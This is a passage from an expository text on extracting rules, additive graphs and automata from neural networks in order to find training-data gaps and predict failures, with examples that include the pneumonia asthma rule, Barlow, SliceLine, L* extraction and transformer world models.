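Darrah and colleagues first tried the method on Fisher's 150 iris flowers, using five-fold cross-validation. The rules agreed with the network on 82% of the flowers. The mismatch is probably due to the rules describing axis-aligned boxes, which can overlap or leave gaps, while the boundary between two of the network's cells runs halfway between their reference points and usually slants. The team considered describing the cells more precisely but worried that the result would be no easier to understand than the network's weights. Later work on the same kind of network used a geometric algorithm whose rules agreed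 with the trained network 100% of the time.

They then used data from an F-15 simulator, with seven input variables and 26 outputs shared among five networks. One rule for pitching motion, with rounded numbers, is that if the Mach number is between 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude between 20,271 and 21,234, the angle of attack between 2.15 and 2.46, and the sideslip angle between −0.079 and 0.004, then the first output is between 0.346 and 0.409. The rule also gives ranges for three more outputs.

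Each flight rule stops at the extreme values in its own group of training examples, whereas the pump rule "P is at most 6" extends over every temperature. The spaces between the flight rules' boxes may therefore be gaps in the training data. For instance, none of the three rules printed in the paper applies at Mach 0.75 and an altitude of 20,000. The network would still produce an output there, from whichever cell was nearest.

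Like a convex hull, though, a box can contain a gap. If one cell of a pump network held the hot settings at low pressure and the cool ones at moderate pressure, its box would stretch across the hot corner. The rules don't include the number of examples behind them, so a reader couldn't distinguish this box from one with data throughout. Counting the examples in each part of the box would reveal the gap.

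The researchers compared the ranges in the rules with those in the project's requirements. They point out that this comparison can expose a bad starting point. If the first cells begin at zero, the network may form rules that include a Mach number or altitude of zero, far outside the conditions it should handle. They also suggest checking whether the outputs change smoothly from one region to the next.

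The researchers note that simulated failures may lead the network to learn from inputs beyond the expected ranges. They propose using rules that exceed those ranges to identify where the project needs more simulation. The paper doesn't describe anyone running such simulations and retraining the network. When it was written, the researchers were still working out how to measure the accuracy of the flight rules, so the only figure for agreement comes from the flower data.

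### Checking each input as it arrives

A system can also check for unfamiliar inputs while it is running, and many methods do this by measuring distance. Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability (2021), designed for environmental maps, scales the features, weights each by its importance to the model, and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest training example. It then divides this by the average distance between training examples. If the result exceeds a cut-off based on distances in cross-validation, the input is outside the area where the model's estimated accuracy applies.

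The weighting makes sense when the model has learned which features matter, but the pump network doesn't use temperature. Temperature would get a weight of zero, so a hot setting at P = 5 would be as close to the data as a cool one. With equal weights, the hot setting would be farther from most of the log, but it might still be near one of the two examples in the corner. Those two isolated examples would have less influence on a density measure, which depends on how many examples are nearby.

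De Bernardi and colleagues use rule-hit histograms, which count how many inputs satisfy each rule, to compare whole batches of inputs from training and use. With the pump network's own rules, this method would miss the fiftyfold rise in visits to the hot corner. The log has 820 settings with P at most 6 and 180 with P above 6, and the controller's forecast has 830 and 170, so the histograms are almost identical. De Bernardi and colleagues learn their rules from data, so their rules could include temperature if it helped to describe the data.

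*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) presents FERL, a method that also learns rules from data. Each rule applies to an input to a degree between 0 and 1, which determines how much evidence the rule contributes towards a class. The remainder counts as ignorance. A rule applies less the further an input lies outside the range of values in the rule's training examples, so an input far outside every rule's range produces almost total ignorance.

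To test this on harder cases, the researchers removed one class at a time from the training data and checked whether FERL recognised its members as unfamiliar. Many of these inputs had ordinary values for every feature the rules tested, so the rules still applied and the ignorance score was uninformative. The researchers therefore used a second score, which measures how unusual an input is on the features that its rules *don't* test. It ranked a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one 77.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the distance to the nearest training examples. This difference is negligible given how much both scores varied between datasets. On two collections of images described by named attributes, the distance measure did slightly better.

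The second score uses the kind of information that the pump rule leaves out, but it works only if the rule covers a suitable region. About a quarter of the 820 settings with P at most 6 are hot, so a high temperature isn't unusual there, but only two of the 220 settings at moderate pressure are hot, so a hot setting's score would stand out among them. FERL would need a split near P = 3 to detect the hot corner.

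*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which uses a solver to find a small set of input features that guarantees the network's answer. As long as those features keep their values, no change to the others within a set limit can alter the answer. The explanation therefore resembles a rule that holds around one input. Wu and her co-authors found that the explanation's size, which is computed using the network itself, is a clue to whether the input is unfamiliar.

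They gave a network trained on handwritten digits 300 images of digits, 300 of everyday objects and animals, and 300 of traffic signs. Explanations were generally larger for the unfamiliar images. A random object or animal had a larger explanation than a random digit 93% of the time, and a random traffic sign did 98% of the time. In both cases, explanation size distinguished the unfamiliar images from digits better than the network's confidence did. These unfamiliar images are very different from digits, so they are an easier test than FERL's missing classes. The method is also slow, averaging 42 seconds per digit on this network.

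Explanation size depends on how easily small changes can alter the answer, not on how much data lies nearby. For a pump setting with T = 80 and P = 4.5, if changes of up to 5 degrees and 1 unit of pressure are allowed, none crosses the network's boundary at P = 6. The explanation therefore contains no features, and by this measure the network's wrong answer would look completely secure.

Rules can also describe normal inputs rather than a classifier. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) uses rules such as "stop signs are red octagons". Separate networks identify the sign's class, colour and shape, and each rule has a weight that reflects how reliably it holds in ordinary data. A blue stop sign violates the rule, which raises its score for being unfamiliar. People can write these rules, or an algorithm can select them using examples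 of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Combining the rules with existing detectors, which look for unusual patterns inside the network, significantly improved detection on several datasets.

This kind of rule suits the pump log well. The rule "if T is above 60, P is at most 3" holds for 200 of the 202 hot settings, so it would get a high weight, and every setting in the hot corner violates it. But it comes entirely from the data and would be the same for any network trained on them, so the engineer still needs the network's own rule to find out that this network classifies the corner as safe.

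## Predicting failure from domain knowledge and from labelled errors

A network's answer in a region with low support is untested, but it may still be right, as the original pump network's answer is for hot settings at high pressure. To predict which untested answers are wrong, an engineer needs information about what the correct answers are. She can compare the network's rules with expert knowledge of the subject, or collect labelled examples that the network gets wrong and learn rules that describe them.

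### The asthma rule

The best-known case of an expert catching a dangerous rule comes from a 1990s project to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight models that predicted whether a patient would die. They used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Each record contained 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

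The main score was the share of predicted survivors who had died. When about 30% of patients were predicted to survive, this share was below 1.5% for all eight models. Their error rates were so similar that, by the paper's estimate, it would take at least 27,000 patients to reliably distinguish another model from logistic regression, and over two million in some comparisons.

One of the eight was a neural network with eight hidden units, and another was a program that learned if-then rules directly from the patient records. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a second program that then selected a subset of these rules, with a heavier penalty for labelling a patient low-risk who later died. At one setting, the selected rules labelled 35% of the test patients low-risk, and 99% of those patients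 survived, which was the level of safety the project's clinicians wanted.

Neither paper mentions asthma as a problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the rule learner found that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls asking the doctors about this at the next project meeting. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. They explained that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then admit them at once, often to intensive care, and this treatment was effective enough to make them less likely to die than other patients.

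The rule was therefore true of the patients in the data but dangerous for the project's purpose. A hospital that followed it might send people with asthma home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive. The test set couldn't expose the danger because its patients had received the same care. Caruana points out that an insurer could reasonably use the same prediction to estimate its costs, since its customers with asthma would still go to hospital.

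The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have dealt with asthma by removing it as a feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they didn't know what else the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

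A separate program learned the asthma rule from the same data as the network; nobody extracted it from the network itself. The team reasoned that if this program had found the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". This is plausible, since the network was more accurate than the rules, but it is an inference. A few membership queries could have tested it by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in some patients' records and checking whether the network's predicted risk fell. The case is good evidence that experts can recognise a harmful rule that a test set would not expose, but it doesn't show that rule extraction would have recovered the rule from the network.

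Counting support wouldn't have revealed this gap either, however finely someone divided the 46 findings. The data included patients with asthma but none treated at home, and the place of treatment was not among the findings. Cooper and colleagues knew that their data came only from hospital patients. They assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but the asthma rule is a case where that assumption fails. They add that the ideal dataset would come from assigning patients to home or hospital at random, which would be unethical.

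### Errors of omission are harder to spot

The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted medical knowledge. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate risk score for each feature, plus scores for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. This model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, did better because they received earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana adds heart disease to the list and says that the old rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. A doctor who had read its rules and deleted the one about asthma would have missed the problems with those two conditions.

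The graphs also revealed a gap in the data. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, with high risk at very low and very high rates and almost no variation between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers investigated and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range, because the database stored every normal or missing value as zero. These zeros accounted for 91% of patients. The researchers found this gap because they could read the model, although the model was not extracted from a neural network.

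The flaw in the pump network's rule "if P is at most 6, safe" is harder to spot than the flaw in the asthma rule, because an engineer has to notice that temperature is missing, which is harder than noticing a false statement. The second pump network's flaw is easier to spot. A graph of its temperature term would show a hotter pump as safer, and an engineer who knows that heat weakens seals would object immediately. This flaw has a similar cause to the asthma rule's. Hot settings in the log were nearly all safe because the operators had lowered the pressure, just as patients with asthma did well because doctors had treated them aggressively.

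### Testing a network's own description against what experts expect

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, extracted graphs instead of rules from neural networks. They trained a sum of curves, one for each feature, to imitate the network's outputs. In one experiment they invented a function of ten features, two of which had no effect, and trained networks to compute it. Because they knew the true function, they could see where each extracted curve differed from it.

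They then used these comparisons to predict the networks' errors. For their larger network, they picked inputs where the extracted curves were wrong, and the typical error rose from 0.14 to 0.17. For a smaller and less accurate network, they picked inputs where the curves were right, and the error fell from 0.48 to 0.42. Both changes were in the predicted direction but modest. The researchers also had perfect knowledge of the right answers, which no expert has, and used only inputs from the networks' training range.

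A second experiment used real credit data and the kind of partial knowledge that experts have. The company that supplied the data had listed 16 features for which the predicted risk should only rise or only fall as the feature increases. The extracted curves met this requirement for 15 of them. The predicted risk should have fallen as the number of months since a customer last opened an account increased, but it rose. To check that this wasn't a flaw in the extraction, Tan and colleagues set the feature to different values in every record and ran the network again, and the prediction rose for 70% of the records.

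This check is worth repeating whenever a rule conflicts with expert opinion, because the rule may describe the network wrongly. If the network does behave as described, the experts may be mistaken, or the pattern may be real but depend on something that will change once the network is in use, as with asthma. In the credit experiment, the researchers confirmed that the network broke the requirement but did not measure whether its predictions for the affected customers were less accurate.

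Curves for single features can also miss failures that depend on two features at once. In another of their experiments, the true function included the product of two features that ranged evenly from −1 to 1. For any value of one feature, the product averaged zero over the other, so it did not show up in the curve. To find such a failure, an engineer needs rules with several conditions, or curves that cover pairs of features.

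### Whether people can predict a network's outputs from rules

Before an engineer can compare a rule with her own knowledge, she has to understand which inputs it covers and what the network will do with them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tested this understanding with people in *Anchors*. An anchor is a rule built around one of a model's predictions. If its conditions hold, the prediction should almost always stay the same, whatever the other features are. For example, one anchor for a model that judged film reviews as positive or negative was "if the review contains *not* and *bad*, positive".

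The algorithm starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds one at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. To test a candidate, it generates inputs that satisfy the conditions, runs the model on them and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Ribeiro and his co-authors required it to stay the same at least 95% of the time. Among the candidates that pass, the algorithm chooses the one that applies to the most inputs.

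They showed anchors to 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For comparison, the students also saw linear explanations, which give each feature a weight for or against the prediction. The students then predicted the model's output on new inputs or answered "I don't know". Two tasks used records of people's incomes and re-arrests, and two used a system that answers questions about an image. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were correct, followed in brackets by the percentage of inputs for which the students made a prediction.

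| Explanation shown | Income | Re-arrest | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 (79.6) | 83.1 (63.5) | 61.5 (39.8) | 68.4 (30.8) |
| One linear explanation | 68.3 (89.2) | 98.1 (55.4) | 57.5 (71.5) | 76.3 (54.2) |
| One anchor | 100 (43.1) | 97.8 (24.6) | 93.0 (31.9) | 98.9 (27.3) |

With one anchor, the students made fewer predictions but were nearly always right, because they had learned where the rule stopped applying. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income task compared with 28.5 with the linear explanation. On the same task, a second anchor led them to make more predictions but lowered their accuracy to 87.4%, slightly below the 89.9% with two linear explanations.

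A later study was less encouraging. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation, including anchors, on text and tables. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases, none of which involved anchors.

A student who correctly predicts all the model's outputs has not predicted any failures, because the task didn't involve the correct answers. She would still have to judge whether each output was right. One anchor for the re-arrest data shows how this judgement can work. Its conditions included being male, black and unmarried, and the model's output was "re-arrested". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from such rules that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

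Anchors can help find gaps because the algorithm can test a rule on combinations of features that the data lack. When the data are a table, it keeps the features named in the rule and fills in the others from a randomly chosen record. Suppose it tests the candidate "if P is above 6, unsafe" on the second pump network. In the log with 202 hot settings, about a fifth of the artificial inputs would get a temperature above 60. If the network outputs "safe" for more than a quarter of these, agreement falls below 95% and the algorithm has to add another condition, such as "T is at most 60". The engineer could then see that the rule doesn't extend to a hot pump.

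However, a single anchor usually covers few inputs. In simulations with neural networks on three tabular datasets, the average anchor applied to between 1.1% and 16.6% of test inputs. Anchors can become very specific near the network's decision boundary, where many of its mistakes are likely to be. One anchor for an income prediction needed nine conditions, so it applies to almost no one else.

### Learning rules that describe the errors

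Experts can only object to a rule if they have an opinion about it, and few would think to ask whether a network recognises purses by their buckles. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern by starting from the network's errors. Its method, Barlow, learns rules that separate the images a network classifies wrongly from those it classifies correctly. Unlike extracted rules, which describe the network's output, these rules describe when the network is right or wrong.

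Barlow uses two measures for any group of labelled examples, which the researchers call a cluster:

- Error rate = errors in the cluster / examples in the cluster
- Error coverage = errors in the cluster / errors in the whole dataset

The earlier cross-validation of the pump log produced 20 errors in 1,000 settings, two of them in the hot corner. The corner's error rate is 2/2, or 100%, and its error coverage is 2/20, or 10%. The base error rate, for the whole log, is 2%. An engineer would like to find clusters with both a high error rate and high error coverage, so that a short rule accounts for many of the errors.

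The method has six steps:

1. Take all the images of one class, such as purses, to study what the network misses. To study false alarms, take all the images that the network assigns to that class.
2. Run the images through a second network and record its features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. This network has learned to resist small deliberate changes to images, which makes its features easier for people to interpret.
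3. Mark each image according to whether the network under study classified it correctly.
4. Keep the 20 features that give the most information about these marks.
5. Train a decision tree with at most three levels to predict the marks from the features.
6. Report each path through the tree whose error rate and error coverage are high enough.

In their evaluation, the researchers required an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the base rate and an error coverage above 20%. To help people understand a feature, they show the images in which it is strongest, heatmaps of the relevant areas, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate it.

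They applied Barlow to a standard ResNet-50 image classifier. These results come from trees with a single test, which checks whether one feature is weak or absent:

| Class | Weak or absent feature | Base error rate | Error rate without the feature | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Monastery | greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35.4% |
| Tiger cat | close-up of face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% |
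| Hog | pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Baseball | stitching | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97.1% |

The baseball rule accounts for nearly all the errors in its class, but about 70% of the baseballs without visible stitching are still classified correctly. For purses, the published figures imply an error rate of about 21% with a buckle and 42% without. An ordinary classifier built from this tree would predict "correct" in both cases, because neither rate exceeds 50%. Singla and colleagues say they intend the rules only to guide engineers towards the causes of failure, not to predict it.

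When Barlow grouped images by their true class and used a single test per tree, it found a cluster that met both requirements in 59.6% of the 1,000 classes. With three levels of tests, this rose to 90%. The researchers built the trees from the classifier's own training images, because there were about 1,300 per class compared with 50 in the validation set. They calculated the error rates on the same images, so these figures show how well the rules describe known errors but not how well they would identify errors on new photographs.

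The researchers also gave Barlow to 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft. Each examined two groups of images, and ten could describe the features in both. Some recognised features that had nothing to do with the task. For example, one feature for seat belts looked like "a hair detector" to a participant. The practitioners most often proposed collecting more data.

### Searching tables for bad slices

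In a table, the features already have names, so a program can search their combinations directly. *SliceLine*, which Svetlana Sagadeeva and Matthias Boehm published in 2021, looks for the combinations of conditions, called slices, where a model does worst. It gives each slice the score

α × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of a high error relative to a large slice. The whole dataset scores zero, so a positive score marks a slice of interest. Adding a condition can never increase a slice's size or its total error. SliceLine uses this to calculate the best score that any narrower slice could reach, and skips whole branches of the search that can't produce a winner.

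On the pump log, the hot corner contains 2 of the 1,000 settings and has an error 50 times the average. With α = 0.95, its score is 0.95 × 49 − 0.05 × 499, or about 21.6. With α = 0.9, the score is about −5.8, and the corner is no longer listed. SliceLine also has a minimum slice size, and any minimum above two would exclude the corner at any α. Barlow's 20% threshold for error coverage would exclude it too. Such limits keep an engineer from chasing errors due to chance, but they also remove the rare regions she is looking for.

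### When people have to describe the slices

Other slice discovery tools group images on which a model performs poorly but do not name the groups. A person then looks at the images and proposes what they have in common, for example "purses on a dark background". *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested this step with human participants and found two problems.

A description that fits most of the images in a slice may also fit many images that the model classifies correctly. The tool selected the slice partly because the model failed on it, so the failures in the slice are not a fair sample of everything that matches the description. A slice might contain 20 misclassified purses on dark backgrounds even though the model recognises hundreds of others like them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* therefore warns against judging a tool by how many images in a slice match a common description.

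Different participants also formed different hypotheses from the same slice, so a description of a slice is only a guess about where the network fails until it is tested. An engineer can choose between the hypotheses by measuring the network's error rate on new labelled images that fit each one and comparing it with the network's average error rate.

A rule extracted from a network trained on tabular data doesn't have this problem, since anyone can check whether an input satisfies "P is above 6 and T is at most 60". For images, both approaches have this problem.

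### Regions without labelled examples

Every method that learns from errors needs labelled examples of them, so neither Barlow nor SliceLine can detect failures in a region that has none. More unlabelled data wouldn't help, because these methods need labels to identify which answers are wrong. Labelling more examples from the same source would improve the estimates only in regions that the source covers.

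An extracted rule gives the network's output even in a region with no logged data, provided that the rule holds there. The second pump network, for example, outputs "safe" whenever T is at least 80 and P is at most 15, because its formula then gives a score of at least 6 − 15 + 10 = 1. The log contains no settings with T above 60 and P above 6, so searching it for errors would find nothing wrong with the rule at pressures above 6.

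The engineer can nevertheless predict that it fails. All 180 settings in the log from a cool pump with P above 6 are unsafe, and she knows that heating a pump doesn't make it safer. A hot pump at those pressures must therefore be unsafe too, so the network is wrong wherever T is at least 80 and P is above 6 and at most 15. She needed no labelled examples from that region, because she could combine the network's rule with labels from a neighbouring region and one fact about pumps.

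If she didn't know how heat affects a pump, she would learn from the same rule only that the network outputs "safe" there. She would have to take measurements at some hot, high-pressure settings to find out whether that output is right.

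## Automata and algorithms extracted from sequence models

The pump network takes two numbers, so a rule can give a range for each. Many networks take sequences, such as the characters of an email address, the turns of a taxi journey or the digits of a sum. A sequence can have any length, and a rule about its fifth symbol is rarely informative. Researchers have therefore extracted automata and short programs, which process a sequence step by step. Some of these have exposed failures that large test sets missed.

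### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads one symbol at a time and moves between states by fixed rules, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts or rejects the sequence. This automaton accepts any string of 0s and 1s that doesn't contain two 0s in a row:

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | If the string ends here |
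|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | A | accept |
| B (has just read a 0) | C | A | accept |
| C (has read 00) | C | C | reject |

A transition is a move from one state to another, and it works like a rule such as "in state B, if the next symbol is 0, go to C". The counterpart of a region is the set of sequences that use a particular transition, and its support is the number of training sequences in that set. If no training string contains 00, the transition from B to C has no support.

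Like an automaton, a recurrent network reads one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it updates a list of numbers called its state vector. A classifier then accepts or rejects the final vector. The vector can take far more values than an automaton has states, so extracting an automaton requires grouping similar vectors together.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe how Omlin and Giles extracted automata from recurrent networks in 1996. They divided the range of each number in the network's state vector into equal intervals, which cut the space of vectors into boxes. From the network's starting vector, they tried every symbol, noted which box each new vector fell in, and continued from there. Each box they reached became a state of the automaton, and a single vector from the box determined that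 state's transitions.

Omlin and Giles demonstrated this on networks with 8 numbers in the vector. Splitting each number's range into two intervals gives 256 boxes, but with 50 numbers it would give more than 10¹⁵. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on their own networks, it did not complete an automaton within 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished ones often had over 60,000 states. The boxes are also fixed in advance, so the method cannot detect when one of them combines a common behaviour with a rare one.

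### Learning the automaton through queries

Weiss and colleagues used L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, to learn an automaton by querying the network. Like Trepan, L* makes membership queries, here about single strings. It also makes equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and request a counterexample if it doesn't.

Suppose the network has learned to reject strings with two 0s in a row. L* could then proceed as follows:

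1. It queries the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts all three, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "00", which the network rejects.
3. L* takes the ending "0" from the counterexample and tries it after each string it has queried. The empty string followed by "0" is acceptable, but "0" followed by "0" is not, so the empty string and "0" must lead to different states.
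4. It extends "0" by one symbol. The network rejects "00" whatever comes next, which requires a third state, while "01" behaves like the empty string.
5. It proposes the automaton in the table above. The equivalence query finds no counterexample, and L* stops.

An equivalence query is hard to answer because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues answer it approximately, by building a second automaton from groups of state vectors. All the vectors start in one group, and the method divides a group only when it has evidence that the group is too broad:

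1. It explores strings in order of length, and tracks both the group that the network's vector falls in and the state that the L* automaton reaches.
2. If the network and the L* automaton classify a string differently, that string is the counterexample.
3. If two strings reach the same group but different L* states, the method finds an ending that the L* automaton accepts after one string and rejects after the other. It then runs the network on both strings with that ending added.
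4. If the network disagrees with the L* automaton on either, the method has found a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the group has mixed two different behaviours, so the method splits it and starts exploring again.

The network classifies every counterexample, so none is a false alarm. But when the two automata agree, both may still differ from the network on a string that the search never reached.

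The method works quickly when the network has learned something simple. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard benchmark languages in under two seconds. In another 54 experiments, with networks trained on randomly generated automata, it recovered exactly the intended language 36 times.

### Errors behind a perfect test score

Weiss and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to recognise simple email addresses. It correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. But extraction soon produced "25.net", which the network accepted as an email address although it has no "@".

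The search returned seven counterexamples, each within about eight seconds. The network misclassified three of them ("25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net"), and the proposed automaton misclassified the other four. A counterexample from L* shows only that the automaton and the network disagree, so someone still has to check each string against the definition of a valid address, which takes little effort for seven short strings.

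The researchers also answered the equivalence queries by random sampling, which in 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one they had supplied at the start. The alphabet has 38 characters, so only about one random string in two million ends in ".net". Strings as short as "25.net" were probably rare in both the training and the test data, which would explain why the test set missed the errors. The researchers had made invalid examples by changing, moving, adding or removing up to nine characters in valid addresses. Every valid address had at least two characters on each side of the "@", so it takes at least three deletions to get a string that short.

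The extracted automaton was of little use. After 178 seconds it had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton. They report the same pattern whenever a network has failed to learn its language: the method soon finds several misclassified strings, then builds a large automaton and runs out of time. An engineer looking for failures would therefore learn more from the misclassified strings than from the automaton.

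A network trained to recognise balanced parentheses correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings, which had parentheses nested up to 11 deep. Each counterexample added one level of nesting to the automaton that L* built, up to a depth of eight, and the final automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. The search for counterexamples also found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. When L* used random sampling to look for counterexamples instead, it reached a depth of only two, agreed with the network on 87% of the strings, and did not find the error.

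### Rare transitions in an average score

Reducing an automaton to a few states makes it easier to read but can remove the transitions with the least support. *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues, 1998) contains a small example. Joachim Diederich and two other researchers had already proposed using extracted rules to find gaps in training data.

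The team took 106 sentences from a primary school reader and replaced each word with its category, such as noun or verb. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next category, and it got 69% of the predictions right on this text. They grouped the network's state vectors into clusters and treated each cluster as a state of an automaton. Where the same state and input led to several states, they kept only the most frequent transition.

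Their ten-state automaton had 45 transitions and predicted 53% of the categories correctly. They then deleted every transition that had occurred fewer than five times, which left 23. The automaton now had no transition for 10.3% of steps, up from 1.7%, but its score hardly changed. The new score is 51% in the paper's text, but the table gives 52% overall and 51% for the steps that still had a transition.

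Nearly half of the automaton therefore accounted for only one or two points of its score. This is partly because, when a transition was missing, the automaton jumped to a fixed "rescue" state and predicted a noun, the most common category, which was often right. Like the income rules that Lal and Mithal pruned, the deleted transitions are the most useful for finding gaps, since each was based on at most four examples.

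### The street map implied by a navigation model

Most current language models are transformers, which process all the symbols in a string together and use components called attention heads to move information between positions. They don't pass a single state vector from one symbol to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) adapt L* to transformers that classify whole strings. They treat the network's final summary of a string as the network's state, and observe how the summary changes as the string grows. They describe these transitions as a simulation, because the transformer never makes them.

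Researchers can also compare a transformer's outputs with a known automaton without examining the transformer's internals. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this for taxi journeys in Manhattan. They represented the street network as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", and the transformers learned to predict the next direction. The true automaton has about 21 million states, one for every combination of current intersection and destination.

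The researchers trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one on random walks through the streets. All three did very well on standard measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

However, checking one turn at a time is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. A one-turn check can miss differences between positions that only affect which moves are legal many turns later.

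They therefore used two measures that look further ahead. Compression takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Distinction takes routes that lead to different states and checks whether the model recognises continuations that are legal from only one of them. They also tested the models on detours, by replacing some of each model's chosen turns with random legal ones. The table gives both scores as percentages, followed by the percentage of journeys that remained valid when each turn had a 0%, 1%, 10% or 75% chance of being replaced:

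| Training journeys | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Altered shortest routes | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The drop from 99% to 69% understates the effect of detours, because only about a third of journeys would have included one. This estimate assumes a 1% chance of a detour at each turn and uses the average length of the shortest-route sequences, which is about 40 symbols. Almost a third of journeys failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a journey fail.

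Shortest routes leave the same kind of gap as the pump log. A driver who always takes the best route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so the data contain few examples of recovery. Random walks fill much of this gap. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the random-walk model had 1.5 billion weights and 91 million training sequences, while the shortest-route model had 89 million weights and 2.9 million sequences. But the model trained on altered shortest routes was as large as the random-walk model and had 31 million sequences, and it performed even worse on detours than the shortest-route model. The type of route therefore seems to matter more than size.

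To see what the models had learned, the researchers reconstructed a street map from the journeys each model generated. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when real streets could not account for a generated journey. Even the map from the random-walk model contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a check, the researchers inserted random errors into correct journeys at the model's error rate. The map from these journeys was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the false streets in the model's map.

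The map shows the problem, but the evidence that it predicts failures is indirect. It comes from comparing three whole models, where those with better compression and distinction scores handled detours better. A stronger test would check whether journeys fail near the false streets in particular. The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored poorly on both measures and failed immediately when they forced it to make unusual moves, while one trained on artificially generated games scored well and played almost perfectly.

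### An addition algorithm and its rare errors

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, came closer to predicting failures on particular inputs. They trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to output the first digit before the others, even though that digit may depend on a carry from the rightmost column.

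By observing which digits each head attends to, and by disabling parts of the network, the researchers worked out its algorithm. To produce a digit in the middle of the answer, the network combines three pieces of information:

- the sum of the two digits in that column, without any carry
- whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds up to exactly 9
- whether the column after that produces a carry

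If the column to the right adds up to 9 and the one after it produces a carry, the algorithm passes the carry through. This works for 45 + 55, where the units produce a carry and the tens add up to 9, so the algorithm correctly puts a 1 in the hundreds. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units has to pass through both the tens and the hundreds. For the thousands digit, the algorithm checks only the hundreds and tens, which both add up to 9 and produce no carry of their own. It therefore writes 0 instead of 1, and the answer comes out as 0 instead of 1,000.

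The algorithm thus predicts an error whenever a carry must pass through two or more columns that add up to 9. With random digits, a column has a 45% chance of producing a carry by itself and a 10% chance of adding up to 9. In a five-digit sum the chain can start in any of three columns, so the predicted errors affect 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.35%, of questions. A network that failed on exactly these questions would be 98.65% accurate.

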